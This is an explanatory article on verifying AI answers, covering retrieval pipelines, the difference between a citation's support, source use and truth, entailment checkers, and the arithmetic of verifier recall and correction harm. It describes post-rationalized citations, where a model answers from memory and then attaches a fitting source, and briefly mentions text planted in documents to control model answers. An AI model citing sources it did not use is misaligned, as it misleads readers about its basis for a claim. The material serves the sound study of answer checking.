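# Checking AI answers before they are used: citation faithfulness, factual accuracy and what verification achieves

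## How AI systems answer from documents

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many products search documents for passages on the subject of a question and include them in the model's input when it answers. AI search engines work this way, as do assistants that answer questions about a company's files. Their answers usually include citations, which let readers look up the source of a statement.

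A citation does not guarantee that a statement is correct. The cited page may exist and cover the subject without supporting the statement, and a page that does support it may be wrong. People who use AI answers for a court filing or a medical question therefore have reason to check them first. The errors a check can catch depend on how the AI system produced the answer.

### One question through a retrieval system

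In the standard design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for a question and gives them to the model before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The system it described had a retriever, which searched 21 million 100-word passages of Wikipedia, and a generator, which wrote the answer. Current systems keep these two parts and add steps around them. This section follows those steps using the question "When did we go to the moon?", an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*.

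Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each file into chunks. In OpenAI's service, these are 800 tokens long by default and overlap by 400. The software then computes each chunk's embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The system may first rewrite the question to resemble search terms, so that "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". It also computes an embedding for the query and finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings. For the moon question, the sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores highest, at 65% similarity, although it shares no keyword with the question. "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" shares the most words with the question but scores 28%. Some services also run a keyword search and merge the results.

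A ranking program then orders the results and can drop those below a set score, and the best go to the model. OpenAI's file search tool has a default limit of 20 chunks. A passage that isn't selected has no influence on the answer, however important it is. The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a sentence that dated the Moon landing to July 1968 would probably score about as well as the correct one.

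The model then writes. Lewis and colleagues expressed the whole calculation in one line, where x is the question, y the answer and z a retrieved passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the best-scoring passages. The first factor is the retriever's probability for a passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer, given the question and that passage. Most current systems skip the sum and put all the chosen passages into one input. In both versions, the generator writes the answer, and its trained parameters influence every word, whatever the passages contain.

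Last, the system attaches citations. When a developer asks Google's Gemini model "Who won the euro 2024?" with web search on, the response links the statement that Spain beat England to an Al Jazeera page and the next sentence to UEFA's site. Each link includes the start and end position of the text it belongs to.

### Memory or document

Those trained parameters hold a good deal of information. What a model learned in training is usually called parametric memory, as opposed to what it reads in supplied documents. Lewis and colleagues found an example of the two working together. Their system was writing a clue about the author of *The Sun Also Rises*. At the word "Sun", it gave heavy weight to one document that mentioned the novel. After that word, the weight was spread more evenly across the documents. When they gave the opening "The Sun" to a comparable model with no documents, it completed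 the title. The document had apparently supplied the start of the title, and parametric memory the rest.

Readers cannot tell from the finished text whether an answer came from the cited document or from the model's memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a system that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then picked a document that fits, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, and its fluency doesn't help to distinguish them because the same model writes the sentence either way.

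The search is often optional. OpenAI's file search runs only when the model calls it, and Google's Gemini model first assesses whether a search could improve the answer. A developer can see in the system's record whether a search took place, but not whether the results affected a given sentence.

### How citations get attached

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, divide the methods by when they add citations. A model can write citations together with the text, or the system can finish a draft first and add citations in a second pass.

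Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer page for the company's Claude models, describes the first kind. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences. As the model writes its answer, it also outputs pointers in a fixed format, which software turns into quoted passages with their positions. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the answer "green" is returned with a citation to characters 0 to 20. The model cannot invent a quotation because the software copies it from the document, and Anthropic has described the pointers as guaranteed to be valid. That guarantee covers only whether the passage exists, not whether it supports the model's sentence. Anthropic also tells developers to check that each value they extract has a citation, since the service does not guarantee one. A model that cites from memory lacks even the guarantee that the cited passage exists. Wallat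 and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

With the second kind, the system writes a sentence before looking for its source. Some systems write from memory alone and then search for support. Others retrieve documents, write from them, and then search again for citations, which may turn up different documents from the ones the model read. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design because they cannot reflect how the answer was produced. A citation written in the same pass as the answer might do so, but this is not guaranteed. A citation found afterwards can be just as useful to a reader who only wants a page that confirms the statement.

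### Research agents and systems that store their own summaries

A basic RAG system searches once, while a deep research agent searches many times and writes a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the common architecture as a loop in which the agent plans sub-questions, retrieves and reads sources, updates its working notes and repeats these steps until it has enough for a report. Its early findings guide its later searches.

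Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which one agent writes a report from what other agents found in the sources. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, each a model with its own search tools and its own part of the question. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, while a complex topic may take more than ten subagents. The subagents send condensed findings back to the lead agent, which writes the report or orders more searches. A separate citation agent then goes through the finished report and the documents to place each citation.

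In basic RAG, the model has the retrieved passage in its input as it writes. Here, the lead agent works from summaries. If a subagent leaves out a qualification, such as that a drug worked only in mice, the report can state the finding without it, and the citation agent will still find a page on the right drug. The citations are added after the text is written, so they have the limits of that method.

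Other systems keep what they write. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed a design with three layers: original sources, which the model reads but never changes; a wiki of summary pages, which the model writes and maintains; and a file of rules for writing and maintaining them. A new source may change 10 to 15 pages. The model answers later questions from the wiki and saves good answers as new pages. It also periodically checks the wiki for contradictions and outdated claims.

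The model does not have to piece everything together again for each question, but a mistake in one answer becomes source material for the next. *The Wiki That Thinks*, an essay on Karpathy's design, gives an example from computer security. SHA-256 is a fast function for scrambling data, and a poor choice for protecting passwords because its speed lets an attacker try billions of guesses a second. Suppose one page recommends it for passwords. The model uses that page to update the page on authentication, then uses the authentication page to write one on account security. Soon four pages contain the error and cite one another, and a search for contradictions finds none. Only a comparison with something outside the wiki could expose the error, which is why the original sources are kept unaltered, although an original that contains the same mistake will not expose it either.

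### Where a check can stand

A checking stage is a step that can pass, flag, correct or block claims in a model's output before they are used. The systems above have four natural places for one.

A source check tests whether a document is genuine, current and worth relying on before the model writes from it. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its research agents favoured websites built to rank high in search results over academic papers, and the company added rules on source quality to the agents' instructions. A source check does not stop the model from misreading a good source.

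A check on the draft compares the finished text with the documents before the reader sees it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one such service. The service takes a draft and a set of reference texts, treats each sentence as one claim, and adds a citation where a reference text fully supports the claim. "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails as a whole because the year is wrong, even though the founders are right. The check takes under half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to run it on every answer. It compares claims only with the texts the developer supplies, so a false statement that appears in those texts will pass.

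A system that reuses its own output needs to check each page before storing it. A commenter on Karpathy's post describes one way to do this. The model compares each new source with the pages it affects and grades any conflict. If a conflict is serious, the process stops and a small program blocks saving until a person has resolved it. However, as the password example shows, a check that covers only conflicts misses an error when all the pages agree.

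The last opportunity to check an answer is just before a decision, when a lawyer, for example, can still open every cited case before filing a brief. By then, errors from all the earlier steps have accumulated, but someone also knows which few claims the decision depends on and can concentrate on checking those.

### Kinds of verifier

The verifier is the person, model or program that checks the answer written by the generator. The simplest verifier is a program that requests each cited web address and reports whether a page comes back. It can catch an invented address, but it passes a live page that contradicts the sentence citing it.

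An entailment model checks the content. It is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three relations: the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), it cannot be true if the premise is (contradiction), or the premise leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" entails that a lunar landing took place in the 1960s and contradicts a first landing in 1971. The hypothesis that Neil Armstrong was aboard is neutral, even though it is true, because the model classifies a hypothesis only by whether it follows from or conflicts with the premise.

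Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, build a checker around an entailment model. A language model first splits the answer into claims. Software divides the source five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 chunks, and the entailment model compares every claim with every chunk. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability in any chunk minus its highest contradiction probability in any chunk. For example, if these are 0.90 in one chunk and 0.95 in another, the score is −0.05. The checker flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a simpler model that labels each claim supported or unsupported, so it does not distinguish claims that the document contradicts from claims that are missing from it.

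A general language model can do the same job if given the claim and the source and asked for a verdict. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the trade-off. Entailment models are small and use little enough computing to run on every answer, but they often struggle when the check takes reasoning. General models reason better and have more knowledge of the world, but they need more computing. Their extra knowledge can also cause errors in a test of support, because the model may pass a claim that matches what it learned in training but is not in the source.

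A person is the slowest of these verifiers but can consult the widest range of sources. Someone who doubts a source can look for a better one or call the organisation that published it.

### Counting what a verifier catches

The unit to count is the claim, a statement in an answer that can be judged true or false by itself. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) say that the claims extracted from a text should follow from it, cover everything in it that someone could verify, and keep the context that a verdict depends on. For example, suppose an answer reports that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric cars. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier may find Smith opposing regulation of health care and mark the claim false, although the answer was right.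 The number of claims also depends partly on how the text is divided, since "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can count as one claim or two.

Two figures then describe a verifier's work. Recall is the share of false claims that it flags. Flag precision is the share of flagged claims that are false. Suppose an answer about the first Moon landing contains ten claims, four of them false, and the verifier flags five:

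| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| True claims | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The verifier flags three of the four false claims, so its recall is 75%, and one false claim reaches the reader. Three of its five flags are correct, so its flag precision is 60%, and the other two flags fall on true claims. Neither figure is very informative alone. A verifier that flagged all ten claims would have a recall of 100%, but its flag precision would be 40%, the share of false claims in the answer. A verifier that flagged only one claim, correctly, would have a flag precision of 100% but miss three of the four false claims.

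Published figures do not all measure the same thing. Oukelmoun and colleagues, for instance, calculate precision and recall over whole answers and count an answer as bad when it departs from its source, even if it is true. A recall of 75% calculated this way measures something different from the 75% in the table.

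## What it means for a cited claim to be supported, and to be true

When an AI system makes a claim and cites a source for it, four things can be right or wrong separately:

- Existence: the source is real, and a reader can find it.
- Support: the source states or implies the claim.
- Source use: the model's answer depended on the source, so a different source could have changed it.
- Truth: the claim matches the world, whatever its source contains.

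A source that does not exist cannot support a claim or influence an answer, though the claim may be true or false. If the source exists, it may or may not support the claim, it may or may not have influenced the answer, and the claim may be true or false. That makes two combinations when the source does not exist and eight when it does, or ten in all.

### One question and six citations

The question "What is the capital of Germany?" illustrates the most important combinations of support and truth. The right answer is Berlin, but some old texts name Bonn, which was West Germany's capital before reunification in 1990.

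| Answer | Cited source | Origin of the answer | Exists | Supports | Used | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | A page that names Berlin as the capital | The page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | The same page | The model's memory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin | A page about Berlin's night-life | The model's memory | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Berlin | An invented web address | The model's memory | No | No | No | Yes |
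| Bonn | An old page that names Bonn as the capital | The page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bonn | A page about the government's move from Bonn to Berlin in 1999 | A misreading of the page | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the night-life example, the claim is true but the citation does not support it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists "correct but unsupported" answers as a separate kind of failure. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives a real case. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

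A research agent can also lose track of a claim's sources before writing the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates claims that no source supports from three other mistakes: an agent relies on an uncited statement from an earlier step, passes on a claim without its citations, or cites only some of the sources behind it. A claim that no source supports should probably be removed, but one that lost its citation may only need it restored.

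A claim can also be false even though its source supports it, because the source may be mistaken or out of date. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page about pandas, a data analysis library. The page correctly states that the command df.append(), which adds rows to a table, works in version 1. Version 2 removed the command, so an answer that recommends it is wrong for anyone who has upgraded.

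The source may also be about different people. Suppose a parent asks about a four-year-old, and the system answers "The drug is safe at this dose", citing a trial report that contains the same sentence. If all the participants were adults, the sentence may be true of them and false for the child. The report supports the sentence as written but not what the parent will understand by it, so it is less clear whether the report supports the answer.

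### The "according to" test

One standard for support deals with such cases by spelling out what a sentence means in its context. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call it "attributable to identified sources". A statement s meets the standard if the system supplies a passage P with it and an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s".

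The test works only if the statement s makes sense by itself. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". Since "he" could be anyone, the statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The passage supports the statement even though it does not mention his age.

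Support therefore includes what a reader can infer from the source, and readers may disagree about which inferences count. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

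This test makes the parent's question easier to answer. In full, the claim is that the drug is safe at this dose for a four-year-old, and a trial in adults does not support that. The full claim also includes the time it refers to. A page dated 1988 does not support "The capital of Germany is Bonn" as a claim about today, though an undated copy of that page might count as support. So a claim that looks supported but false can turn out to be unsupported when spelled out in full. A program that compares only the bare sentences will miss some failures of support that a careful person would catch.

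Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each output in two steps. The annotators first decided whether they could understand the output. They did not see the source at this step, because they might have used it to fill in gaps in an unclear text. They then compared the output with the source and had to reject it if it left out important context or changed even a small detail.

The standard deliberately excludes truth. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and argue that judging factuality also requires a separate assessment of the source's quality. This keeps the task manageable, because annotators can judge support by comparing two texts, whereas judging truth can take open-ended research. Separate results also help show whether to fix the model, which may have misread a source, or the document collection, which may contain a bad one.

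Concluding that a supported claim is true requires knowing something about the sources. According to Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, one supporting source is enough to take a claim as true if the set of sources is up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions. A curated set of manuals might meet those conditions, but the open web does not. They add that a claim about how well a drug works may require all the relevant studies. One favourable trial supports such a claim even if five others found no effect.

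### When a citation is faithful

The "according to" test does not cover source use either. The system has to supply a passage, but the passage need not have played any part in the answer. Wallat and colleagues add that requirement. They call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document a is among those that the system retrieved.
2. The document a supports s.
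3. The document a had a causal effect on s.

In an example about Germany's capital, a model retrieves two documents. One contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and the other "Berlin has the best night-life". Citing the first document is faithful if the model took "Berlin" from it, and correct but post-rationalized if the answer came from memory. A model that only searches for the word "Berlin" may cite the second document, which would be both post-rationalized and wrong.

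A citation is faithful only if the system retrieved the document, so a real paper that a model cites from memory does not qualify, even if it supports the claim. None of the conditions requires the claim to be true, so the answer "Bonn", taken from an outdated page, can have a faithful citation and still be false.

The causal condition is the hardest to test. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is somewhat abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way, such as from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment tests only the second requirement, which the Heath Ledger citation also fails. The first is difficult to apply because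 a model that used the document may fall back on its memory after the change and give the same answer, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model had ignored the document.

### Terms with several meanings

Published figures are easy to misread because researchers use the same words for different properties. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that follow from the retrieved text. This measures support, so a model that wrote everything from memory could still get a perfect score if the retrieved text supported every claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reserves "citation faithfulness" for cases where the model's internal computation used the cited document.

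"Factual accuracy" is just as ambiguous. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether answers are factually accurate "with respect to given context", meaning a document the user supplies. The model must not draw on outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document. If the document names Bonn as Germany's capital, "Bonn" counts as accurate and "Berlin" does not. The paper clearly distinguishes this from accuracy about the world, which the benchmark does not test.

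*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores the "factual accuracy" of claims in research agents' reports by comparing each claim with the page it cites. A claim scores 1 if the page supports it and 0 if the page contradicts it, does not contain it or leaves it uncertain. The scores of 39% to 77% for leading models therefore measure how often the cited page supports the claim, and some claims that scored 0 may be true.

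"Attribution" covers even more. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, found that researchers routinely conflate three tasks under this name: finding a passage on the right topic, judging whether evidence supports a sentence that an AI system wrote, and judging whether evidence supports a short claim in a fact-checking test. Worledge and colleagues note that some researchers attribute an output to sources that confirm it (corroborative attribution), while others attribute it to the training data that influenced it (contributive attribution).

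From here on, "support" means that the cited source backs the claim, and "source use" means that the answer depended on that source. "Citation faithfulness" requires both. "Factual accuracy" means that the claim is true. Where researchers use these terms differently, their results appear under the property they measured.

### Whether source use matters once a claim has support

Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany has little reason to care how the model found the answer, as long as a reliable page confirms it. Worledge and colleagues observe that whether a source corroborates an output does not depend on which model wrote the output, and they list question answering and fact-checking among the uses that need only corroboration. People also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody considers the reference worthless for that reason.

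A post-rationalized citation might even be stronger evidence than a citation for an answer copied from a page, because the answer then has two sources, the model's training data and the page. But this is true only if the two are independent, and the page may itself have been in the training data. The model also has to choose the page without favoring those that agree with its answer. Suppose it remembers one dose of a drug, and only one of four retrieved pages gives that dose. If it cites that page, the citation passes a test of support, but the reader never learns about the other three.

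Source use matters more to someone who has to predict what a system will do when its documents change. Suppose one system answers questions about pandas by reading the documentation, and another answers from memory and attaches citations. While the documentation describes version 1, both recommend df.append() and cite the right page. These answers are supported and true, so checking them for support and truth would not distinguish the two systems. When the documentation moves to version 2, the system that reads it stops recommending df.append(), but the other may keep recommending it.

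An organisation that checks every answer for support would catch the mistake, because the new documentation does not support the old command. Such a check is less help to an organisation that tests a system once and then relies on it, or to one that has left the old page in its collection.

Knowing which text a model used also helps to explain its errors. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and writes a false claim. A search for text that led to the claim finds the misread passage, even though a search for text that supports the claim may find nothing, and a person can then correct the answer. The same kind of search can find text that an attacker has planted in a document to control the model's answers.

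van Dort and Heuss are concerned about readers who cannot assess technical documents themselves and take a citation as a reason to trust the answer. In their example, a model recalls an answer about drug interactions and cites a document that happens to confirm it. The example is not entirely convincing, because the confirmation is real whatever the model did. The reader is in more danger when the document does not confirm the answer, and that is a failure of support.

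For a single claim, then, knowing whether the system actually used the cited source adds little to a good check of support that also looks for contradicting sources. It matters much more when evaluating a system that people will rely on after its documents change.

### Which check tests which property

| Property | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open the address or look up the title | Whether the source supports the claim |
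| Support | Compare the claim with the source | Whether the source is right, and whether the model used it |
| Source use | Change or remove the source and run the model again, or examine the model's internal computation | Whether the source supports the claim, and whether it is right |
| Truth | Compare the claim with reliable evidence beyond the cited source | Whether the citation supports the claim |

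Even checking whether a cited page exists can give the wrong result, because the link test that Onweller and colleagues use also fails pages that are behind a paywall or block automated visitors. They add a relevance test, which a page passes if it is on the same topic as the claim. Relevance is a weaker requirement than support, since a page about a drug can be relevant to a claim about its dose but give a different dose.

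A test of support should check whether each claim has a citation that supports it, rather than check only the citations given. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the book's title and for the word "novel", but none for "three months", which the user had asked about. All of these citations could be correct, and the main claim would still have none. *Citation recall*, the share of claims that their cited sources support, would count that claim as unsupported. Citation recall measures the answer and is different from a verifier's recall, which is the share of false claims the verifier catches.

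For source use, the simplest method is to remove the source and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer:

drop = log p(answer | question, all documents) − log p(answer | question, documents without the cited one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the outdated page lowers the probability of "Bonn" from 0.80 to 0.02. The natural log of the probability falls by about 3.7, so the answer depended heavily on that page. If the probability of "Berlin" falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, its log falls by about 0.01.

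Removing each passage in turn takes a lot of computing when there are many passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove random sets of sentences, record how the probability of the answer changes, and fit a simple linear model that gives each sentence a score. In one of their examples, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

A small drop is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the page, or it may have had the same information from another document or its memory. Trinh and colleagues studied the effect of memory by comparing how four methods ranked passages before and after the model had further training on some of the same material. On a scale where 1 means that the two rankings match, the methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers regard this as a fault in the methods, since a passage that supports the answer can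 get a low score merely because the model has learned its content. A low score may still correctly indicate that the model didn't need the passage, but it is a poor guide to whether a reader does.

Changing the information on a page can reveal more about whether a model used it than removing the information. A model that has learned that Berlin is Germany's capital will probably answer "Berlin" with or without the page. If someone edits the page to name Bonn and the model then answers "Bonn", the page can evidently determine the answer. If the model still answers "Berlin", it may have relied on its memory only because the edited page conflicted with it, so the test does not show whether the model used the page in the original run.

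van Dort and Heuss argue that a test of faithfulness has to look inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 8B once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to find which of them affected the decision to cite. The decision relied heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document. This is evidence about what triggers a citation, which is a separate matter from what produced the answer. A model could take its answer from a document and still place the citation by matching names. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial service usually do not have.

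A claim's truth is the only property that tests on the model and its cited source cannot establish. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and a page that copied the cited source will repeat its mistakes. Some claims can be tested more directly. For example, anyone unsure whether df.append() works can run it in their version of pandas.

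## What a separate check can achieve in theory

The case for checking AI answers separately rests on four premises:

1. The generator makes some false claims, and its text does not show which ones they are.
2. A verifier can tell many of the false claims from the true ones.
3. Acting on the verifier's flags corrects more claims than it spoils.
4. The errors it removes would have cost more than the check does.

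If all four premises are true, the check is worth adding. Hardly anyone disputes that generators make mistakes, but each of the other three can be false, and simple arithmetic shows when.

### The error rate after a check

Suppose that a share p of the claims in an answer are false. The verifier flags a share r of the false claims (its recall) and a share f of the true ones. Someone, or a program, then tries to correct every flagged claim. This works for a share s of the flagged false claims, but it also makes a share h of the flagged true claims false, which is correction harm. The error rate after the check is the sum of three parts:

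error after the check = p(1 − r) + pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)fh

The errors that remain after checking and correction are false claims that the verifier missed, false claims that it flagged but nobody managed to correct, and true claims that a correction made false.

Take a verifier with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, and corrections with s = 0.9 and h = 0.2. These values are only for illustration, since measured ones differ between verifiers and tasks. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

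| | 10% false at the start | 1% false at the start |
|---|---|---|
| False claims before the check | 100 | 10 |
| Missed by the verifier | 20 | 2 |
| Flagged but not repaired | 8 | 0.8 |
| True claims made false | 9 | 9.9 |
| False claims after the check | 37 | 12.7 |

The check cuts an error rate of 10% to 3.7% but raises an error rate of 1% to about 1.3%. The verifier is equally good in both cases. When the generator makes fewer errors, the verifier has fewer to find and slightly more true claims to flag by mistake, so the share of its flags that are correct falls from 64% to 14%.

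The check breaks even when it corrects as many claims as it spoils:

prs = (1 − p)fh, so p = fh / (rs + fh) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%

Below that rate, higher recall does not help much. If 1% of the generator's claims are false, a verifier that caught them all would still leave an error rate of 1.1%. Halving the share of true claims that the verifier flags would instead bring the rate down to 0.8%. People choosing a verifier for a good generator should therefore look at its false alarms first.

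*The Future of Facts* (2026) sets a similar standard for verdicts alone: a useful verifier has to be right more often than a program that passes every claim. If 10% of claims are false, that program is right 90% of the time, and the verifier above is right about 93.5% of the time. If only 1% are false, the program is right 99% of the time and the verifier about 94.9%. This comparison treats missed errors and false alarms as equally bad, which they seldom are.

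Deleting the flagged claims instead of correcting them avoids correction harm. The share of false claims among those that remain falls whenever the verifier flags a larger share of false claims than of true ones. In the example, it falls from 10% to 2.3%, or from 1% to 0.2%. But the reader also loses information. At the 1% error rate, deletion removes about 50 true claims along with 8 false ones.

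Another option is to have the generator try again until the verifier accepts an answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the benefit of this "verifier gain" and measure it as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's own accuracy. For the verifier above and a generator that is right 90% of the time, the gain is 7.7 percentage points. Verifier gain is an upper limit that assumes unlimited attempts. In tests on 144 pairs of models, it predicted the actual improvement better when the generator had ten attempts than when it had three.

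### Errors that the sources contain

A support check compares a claim with its cited source, so even a perfect check passes a false claim when the source contains the same mistake. Suppose again that 10% of claims are false, and that the model copied 30% of these accurately from a source that was wrong. A perfect support check can flag only the rest, so its recall for false claims is at most 70%, and at least 3% of all claims stay false.

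If an imperfect check catches 80% of the false claims that lack support, it catches 56% of all false claims (0.8 × 0.7). With the other values unchanged, the error rate after correction is 5.9% instead of 3.7%.

A support check can also introduce errors. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is Germany's capital, but the only relevant page in the collection is outdated and names Bonn. The verifier correctly finds that the page does not support the answer. If a program then rewrites the answer to match the page, it turns a true claim into a false one. Looking for another source or marking the claim as unsupported would be safer.

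Better records of the check do not remove this limit. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record for claims that AI agents make, which an auditor can test again later. The record includes the source's address and a digital fingerprint of the source's text, so an auditor can tell if the text has changed. Kadaboina assumes the sources are honest, and says the method does not prevent someone from publishing false content at an address they control. In a medical case, the record can confirm that a lab value matches the patient's file, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

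A claim-by-claim check also misses omissions. A report on a drug could pass if it listed the benefits accurately but left out the side effects. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that, in a mathematical model of text generation, inspecting a text piece by piece is ineffective when its quality depends on the whole.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

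A common argument for verifiers is that checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. For example, solving an equation may take many steps, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it back in.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that verification produced larger gains in mathematics and logic than in subjects that depend on factual knowledge. A model that has not learned when a treaty was signed is no better able to judge a proposed date than to supply one. If it can open the treaty, it only has to compare two dates. For factual claims, most of the verifier's advantage therefore has to come from evidence, and a second opinion from memory adds much less.

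A model can usefully check its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages that a verifier may have over a generator with the same parameters. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. It can focus only on one claim and look up a source for it, whereas the generator had the same tools but nothing had prompted it to check that claim. It can also follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures.

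A model that checks its own answer without new evidence may just be answering the same question again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was as a verifier and how convincing its wrong answers were. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

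When the models answered the questions again without seeing the original answer, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model named a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without being shown either answer. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer.

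### When verifiers miss the same errors

Adding a second verifier helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If each of them misses a share m of the false claims, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + φm(1 − m)

The correlation between two verifiers' misses, φ (phi), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both verifiers always miss the same claims. If each verifier misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, the second catches four-fifths of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 4%. If φ is 0.5, the second catches two-fifths of the errors the first missed, and together they miss 12%.

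Even when verifiers are independent, their false alarms add up. If two verifiers each flag 5% of the true claims, and a flag from either triggers a correction, together they flag almost 10%. With the earlier values for corrections, the pair reduces a 10% error rate to 3.1%, only slightly better than the 3.7% from one verifier, and raises a 1% error rate to 2.1%.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three sets of data: answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and ratings from 20 models of how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so for the multiple-choice questions the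 researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options for each question. On the HuggingFace data, which had more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. These baselines make the evidence for the conclusion look stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

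Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace data and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model's errors about 5.5 points more often. Using a verifier from another company therefore gives some protection against shared errors, but probably less as models improve.

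Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. A developer who uses an AI judge to evaluate a checking stage can therefore overestimate how well that stage works.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to a support check. Nine models from seven families judged entailment between pairs of sentences. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

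effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

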